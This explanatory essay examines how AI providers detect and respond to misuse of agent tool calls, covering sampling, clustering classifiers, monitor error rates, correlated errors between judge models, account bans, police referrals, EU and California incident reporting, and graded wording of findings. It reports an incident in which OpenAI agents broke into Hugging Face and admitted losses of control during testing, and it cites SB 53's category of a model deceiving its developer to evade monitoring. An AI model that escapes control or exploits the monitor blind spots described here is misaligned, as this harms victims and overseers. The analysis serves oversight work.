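Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so an agent that makes many calls counts many times. If ten payments agents each make 40 calls a night and one coding agent makes 4,000, coding accounts for 91% of the calls but only one of the eleven agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments with long chains of calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files. Its "nearly 50%" is a fair estimate of the share of calls, but not of the share of agents or customers.

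The choice of unit affects the results of other studies too. In Stein's data on public tools, those that act on the world, rather than read or analyse data, make up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads.

Stein also collected results from several other studies. Those below all involve agents or tool use to some extent, but they count different things. OpenRouter, the gateway mentioned earlier, counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Comet is a web-browsing agent made by the search company Perplexity.

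| Data | Unit | Share in computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | 92.0% |
| Public MCP tools | Published tools | 65.8% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58.0% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
| Comet | Queries | 30.4% |

All of these shares are large, considering that Stein estimates such occupations at 1.8% of the world's workforce. The finding that agents do a lot of software work therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's classifier, though the exact share varies with the unit and the product. Downloads lean towards developers. Stein found that software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The 51.7% doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's "nearly 50%", because both figures come from Anthropic's traffic at about the same time.

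None of the other studies in Stein's comparison gives a share for tools that act on the world. They are even less useful for checking Anthropic's figures on supervision or irreversible actions.

When a provider looks for misuse by sampling individual calls, it can get a good picture of attackers who make many calls but almost none of someone who steals a modest amount in a few. If it examines one call in every thousand, an attack that takes 10,000 calls will contribute about ten to the sample. The employee's five false payments of £970 have about a 0.5% chance of contributing even one.

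### Small groups that drop out

The published clusters may omit a rare activity even when the sample contains it. Anthropic's system excludes any cluster with too few calls or too few customers, so a single group running its own espionage campaign could easily fall below the minimum.

This rule protects customers' identities, since a description of what one customer does can reveal who the customer is. Anthropic's August threat model lists a recognisable company's unannounced product plans among the things a cluster might expose. But most popular activities are legal, while the most worrying ones may have only one or two practitioners, so the rule removes a disproportionate share of what an investigator would want to find. Simple tallies, such as the 0.8%, should still include calls from small groups, though they don't describe what those groups do.

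The February post doesn't name the tool that made the clusters, but it was probably Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how to read the tool's results. Claude first writes a short answer to a question about each conversation. Software then converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar answers, and Claude names and describes each group.

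The cluster descriptions tend to "assume the worst". Claude is prompted to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps to surface real harms but also flags harmless conversations. Claude also has its own tendency to name problems, even minor ones. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a label often fits the most worrying conversation in a cluster better than the typical one.

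If the February study had the same bias, that bias could have affected the names of its riskiest clusters, such as the one about backdoors "disguised as legitimate development features". "Disguised" describes intent and may fit some calls in that cluster much better than others.

In an earlier test, roughly 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. The test covered only the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic warns against citing the figure to support judgements about how a model behaved. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow or shrink without any change in what people are doing. To estimate how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the open-ended clusters only to see what each category contains.

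### Letting outsiders ask the questions

All of the February figures come from a company describing its own product. Outside researchers might ask questions that are less convenient for a provider, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a first attempt to let them do so. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. They saw only aggregated results, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but had no other say in the findings.

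The pilot did not test the tool-call figures because its data came from users of Anthropic's own apps, not API customers. It did show how easily a question can go wrong when nobody can read the underlying text. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

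As part of the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic therefore plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect users better but also remove more rare activities from future studies.

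### Why a good average can't settle one case

Some errors cancel out when a provider averages scores across many calls. Suppose Claude's risk scores are typically off by 2 points, and are as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 scores will typically be off by only 0.02, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores (2 / √10,000 = 0.02). The score for any one call is still typically off by 2, however many calls the provider averages.

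Reading more calls doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If Claude scores every call 1 point too low, the average will also be 1 point too low. Review that happens outside the transcripts causes this kind of error, because a larger sample includes more calls that a manager later approved but still doesn't show the approvals.

A provider can measure a trend even if its estimates are off by a constant amount. If the true average rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and Claude rates both a point too low, the provider will still see a rise of half a point. But the provider has to be sure that the error stayed the same. A new version of the classifier, or customers starting to run more security tests, could produce the same rise even if the true average hadn't changed.

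A model's estimates of how long programming jobs take can track their relative lengths well and still be far off for individual jobs. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how long jobs would have taken without AI with 34 human estimates, 26 of them from people who had done the work themselves. The two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. But the model's estimates were on average only within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with occasional larger misses. If the model estimated an hour for a job, a person might estimate twenty minutes or three hours.

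Such a model could help determine whether one group of jobs is generally longer than another, but it would be a poor basis for billing a client. The correlation would still be 0.83 if the model doubled all its estimates, so it doesn't capture that kind of error.

Similarly, Anthropic's 73% figure doesn't mean that the payment to Harlow Office Supply had a 73% chance of human involvement. About half of the calls behind that figure were for software engineering, and companies may well supervise payments differently from code edits. A figure for payments agents alone would be a better starting point, and one for payments over £1,000 would be better still. But each narrower group contains fewer calls, and the classifier's errors may differ between groups. If the group is narrowed to this company alone, the provider is back to asking whether a manager approved the £4,850, which would have to be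 checked in the company's own approval records.

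## Deciding what to do and how to state the finding

Asking the payments company for its approval records takes someone's time, so a provider can't do it for every session and needs a reason to check this payment. Often the reason is that a monitor flagged the session. The rarer misuse is, the more likely a flag is to be a false alarm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles one million sessions in a month, 100 of them are misuse, and its monitor flags 90 of those. If the monitor's false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless sessions. A reviewer who opens a flagged session at random has less than a 1% chance of finding misuse.

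| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share after an independent second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 89% |

The last column assumes that the second check looks only at flagged sessions, catches 90% of the misuse among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In the first row, that leaves 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Reviewers read about 180 sessions instead of 10,000, but the provider misses 19 cases of misuse instead of 10.

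The same monitor is far more useful on accounts the provider already has reason to suspect. If a tip points to 1,000 sessions and 100 of them are misuse, the monitor with the 1% false positive rate flags 90 correctly and 9 wrongly, so 91% of its flags are correct.

False flags also accumulate for large customers. At a 1% false-flag rate, an honest company with 5,000 sessions a month would get about 50 a month. Even at 0.1%, it would have a 99% chance of getting at least one that month, if the errors are independent. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would soon lose nearly all its big customers.

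### Two monitors reading the same text

The second check helps so much because the example assumes that its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If the second monitor instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false flags would remain alongside the 81 correct ones at the 1% rate, and only 1.6% of flags would be correct.

Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. That sounds low, but the ten judges together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same answer, where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

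effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By the same formula, two monitors with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent monitors.

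Choosing a better second model may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. If a provider uses its second-best model to check its best model's flags, the two are therefore especially likely to share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

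These studies tested models on tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and grading answers, so the correlation between two misuse monitors could be higher or lower. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. For these examples, a provider could use sessions where it knows the truth, such as its own security tests.

Two monitors can also share a blind spot that doesn't come from their training. If the payment went to a stand-in bank and nothing in the transcript mentions it, both monitors and any human reviewer would lack the fact that would clear the customer. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it backs up its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that run afterwards. A stronger model can correct a careless reading, but it can't tell from the transcript which bank received the payment, so someone has to check elsewhere.

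### How sure a provider needs to be

A provider can act on weak evidence if the action does little damage when the evidence turns out to be wrong. Let p be the chance that a flag is correct, W the cost of acting against an honest customer, and M the loss that acting would prevent if the flag is correct. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M)

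Suppose asking the payments company a question wastes £20 of staff time if nothing is wrong and prevents a £4,850 loss if something is. Asking is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.4%, so it is justified even for the monitor whose flags are correct 0.9% of the time. Closing the account might cost an honest company £50,000 in late fees and stopped work. Closing it to prevent the same £4,850 loss would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 91%, which is higher than any figure in the table.

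The formula doesn't account for who bears the losses. Most fall on customers and their victims, and a provider may care more about its own. Some losses, such as a death, are hard to put in pounds. The formula also assumes that asking works, which it won't if the question goes to the employee who invented the supplier. The provider would do better to ask someone who didn't build or run the agent for a checkable fact, such as who approved invoice 2291 and when.

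### Refusing a request

A provider can refuse a request based on a proposed tool call alone, without knowing whether any tool would have run, because it only has to decide whether its model should supply the answer. It needs more evidence to claim that someone was harmed, since a proposed call doesn't show that anything happened.

Anthropic's cyber safeguards work on this basis. Guru and colleagues write that its most capable models now have real-time safeguards that block prohibited activity, such as ransomware development or mass data theft, at the level of the single request. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

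- Prohibited uses, such as writing malware or extracting stolen data. The classifiers aim to block all of them.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Anthropic blocks these too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though it still blocks a large fraction.
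- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more honest work, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but it blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders.

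These classifiers do not cover fraud or general financial crime. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, but does not list which. Testing a payment network for weaknesses would fall into the high-risk category, but using the network to pay a fake supplier would not fit any of the four categories.

### What a wrong block costs a security tester

According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier given only the request will therefore block some honest testers. They lose time, and a flaw they could have demonstrated may go unfixed while they wait.

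Helton describes such a block in Claude Code in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. The error message offered a form for requesting an exemption and suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days later, so the mistake did little harm.

Others may wait longer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) checks security workers and then relaxes the safeguards for them. The target for a decision is two days for defensive work and two weeks for penetration testing, but reviews were taking longer in October because of high demand. Individuals can't apply for the penetration testing tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client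 reference from the last 12 months. A good tester who set up a company in the spring would have to wait until the following year or work through another company.

The programme requires an in-house testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which transcripts rarely show. This confirmation is still only the applicant's claim. Anthropic also continues to prohibit some activities for everyone, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

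Anthropic warns in its guidance that approved members can still be blocked by mistake. In a letter to one customer, Anthropic (2026) explained how to report a suspected false positive so that staff could review the block. Such appeals also give the provider rare information about its monitor's errors, although they leave out people who give up and use another model.

### Limiting or closing an account

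Closing an account stops everything the customer does with the API, including work that no monitor flagged, so it should require more than one alarming call. The provider needs reason to believe that the same person made the harmful requests, that they weren't part of an authorised test, and that nobody was using a stolen key. It doesn't need evidence that anyone was harmed, because an account that repeatedly requests working ransomware has broken the rules whether or not anyone ran it.

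Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators review the activity to understand what the user was doing, work out who was behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. That wording suggests Anthropic can ban an account without ever identifying its owner. That seems right, but publicly accusing a named person would require better evidence.

With thousands of flags, investigators also have to choose which accounts to read first. The banned accounts that Guru and colleagues scored suggest that the number of attack techniques an account uses is a poor guide. That number had a correlation of only 0.27 with Anthropic's risk score, and the highest-scoring group used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users each did. Lateral movement, discussed earlier, was a better sign of risk.

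OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes a more detailed procedure for requests seeking child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT ends the conversation and displays a warning, and OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily. The user gets an explanation by email and can appeal. Repeated violations can lead to permanent closure, but only after a separate review.

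Those steps apply to personal ChatGPT accounts but not to business workspaces, where closing an account would cut off many innocent people. On the API, a provider can reduce that harm by suspending one key or one end user, if the customer labels its users reliably. If the suspicion is right, though, limits warn the fraudster and give them time to move elsewhere.

### Warning a possible victim

A provider can warn an organisation without knowing whether an attack worked. If the log contains commands aimed at a company's server, the provider can send the company the address, the times and the type of attack, and ask it to check its own records. The provider needs to identify the right organisation, which can be difficult when a real company shares a name with a fictional one.

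A false warning may set off days of needless investigation, and its details could expose a customer's confidential work. Failing to warn is often worse, because victims may not notice the intrusion, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. But Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack on it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Even when a victim has already stopped an attack, the provider's log can help by showing what the attacker was trying to do.

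In the payments example, the customer is the likely victim, so the provider can warn them and ask about the payment in the same message. It should describe the payment without accusing Harlow Office Supply, which may be a real shop with a slow website.

### Telling the police

The best-documented arguments about police referrals concern ChatGPT conversations, not tool calls, but the difficulty is similar because someone has read alarming text and doesn't know what its author will do.

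OpenAI held a meeting in the summer of 2025 about when to refer users to the police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The company typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year, and investigators wanted many more. The legal team argued for more privacy, and OpenAI pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

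OpenAI decided not to report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. As far as employees knew, he hadn't hurt anyone. The company also decided not to report a user whose descriptions of gun violence had alarmed staff. In February 2026, that user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI now says it would refer such an account.

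The two cases looked alike from inside the company, and knowing how they turned out doesn't give us a rule for the next one. A threat to life can justify a referral at a much lower p than a £4,850 payment could, because its M is so large, but the provider still needs to tell the police exactly what it knows.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its new figure. If the Journal's number is right, OpenAI made more referrals in those three months than in the previous six years. The increase could reflect a lower threshold, more users or more threats, and we can't tell from either number how many referrals were justified. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticizes Anthropic for reporting two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for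 doing so.

### What the reporting laws assume a provider knows

Some reports are compulsory. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. The model must have led, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent calls a tool to shut down a water pump and the customer's software returns "done", the provider still doesn't know whether anyone lost their water supply.

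A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, says that providers who sign the code commit to having the staff and procedures to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. The European Commission considers it essential that they start recording information before an incident occurs. So although the duty to report depends on harm, a provider can't reasonably wait for a victim to contact it. It should follow up a worrying transcript and record what it learns.

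The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its draft guidance on serious incidents covers providers of high-risk AI systems instead, but the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests using it as a reference point. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

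California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this results in death or injury;
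- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last can occur before any harm has been done. The second also requires enormous harm, since the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft covered more incidents, but amendments narrowed some categories to those "that actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

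One route to a catastrophic risk is a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A provider often can't tell whether there was such oversight, because a customer's staff may approve each step in software the provider can't see.

Even confirmed harm may not have to be reported. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had no doubt about the intrusion, yet a state official testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI has since proposed an amendment, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes it as supporting a duty to monitor models for conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A provider could meet that standard by reading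 proposed calls, without waiting for evidence of damage. But the proposal covers models in training or evaluation, not customers' agents.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the state's portal, so victims can supply facts that the developer lacks. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

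A £4,850 fraud would trigger neither law. The provider would have to decide for itself whom to tell.

### Wording the finding

Loose wording can make a modest finding sound dramatic. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The complaint, which no court has tested, says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 break-ins.

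Hugging Face could be much more exact about its own systems. It reported that the agent had accessed five customer datasets and said it had found no impact on other customer-facing material.

Hedging helps only if the reader knows what evidence the claim is based on. According to The News International's *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, OpenAI said that a dating scam "likely defrauded" hundreds of people a month. "Likely" is a useful warning, but the estimate could be based on victims' complaints, payment records or the scammers' own boasts.

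A provider can avoid this by using four grades that each name a kind of evidence. The payments example would read as follows (the date and outside evidence are invented).

| Grade | Evidence it needs | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The original response in the provider's log | "On 3 March the model proposed paying £4,850 to Harlow Office Supply for invoice 2291. We do not know whether the payment was made." |
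| Reported as done | A result from the customer's software | "The customer's software reported the payment as 'accepted'. We have not confirmed that a bank received it." |
| Corroborated | Evidence from a source the customer doesn't control | "A fraud alert from another bank lists a £4,850 transfer on 3 March to a payee of the same name. The company has not yet replied to us." |
| Confirmed by the affected party | A check by whoever bore the loss, using its own records | "The company's bank statement shows that £4,850 left its account on 3 March. It says that the supplier does not exist and that it has not recovered the money." |

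The grade doesn't rise if the agent later writes that it paid the bill, or if the customer's software returns a bank statement as a tool result, because both come through the customer. If the company's finance director checks the bank's records at the provider's request, that is confirmation, though a careful provider would still want to know whether the director could be involved.

Each claim needs its own grade. The last row confirms a payment and a loss, but it doesn't show who invented the supplier. If the company suspects an employee, the finding should attribute that suspicion to the company, because the provider can't confirm it from its log and someone wrongly named could lose their job.

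A finding can also turn out to be harmless. If the manager rejected the payment, the provider should write that the model proposed it, that the software reported it as accepted, and that the company says no money moved. The first two statements are needed to show how the suspicion arose, and the third is needed so that an honest customer does not remain under suspicion.

Providers should be equally careful with totals. Suppose a provider reviews 40 suspicious payments. It finds an "accepted" result for 38 of them and outside evidence for three, and the company tells it that one was fraudulent. The provider should publish all four numbers instead of reporting 40 fraudulent payments, because only one fraud is confirmed.
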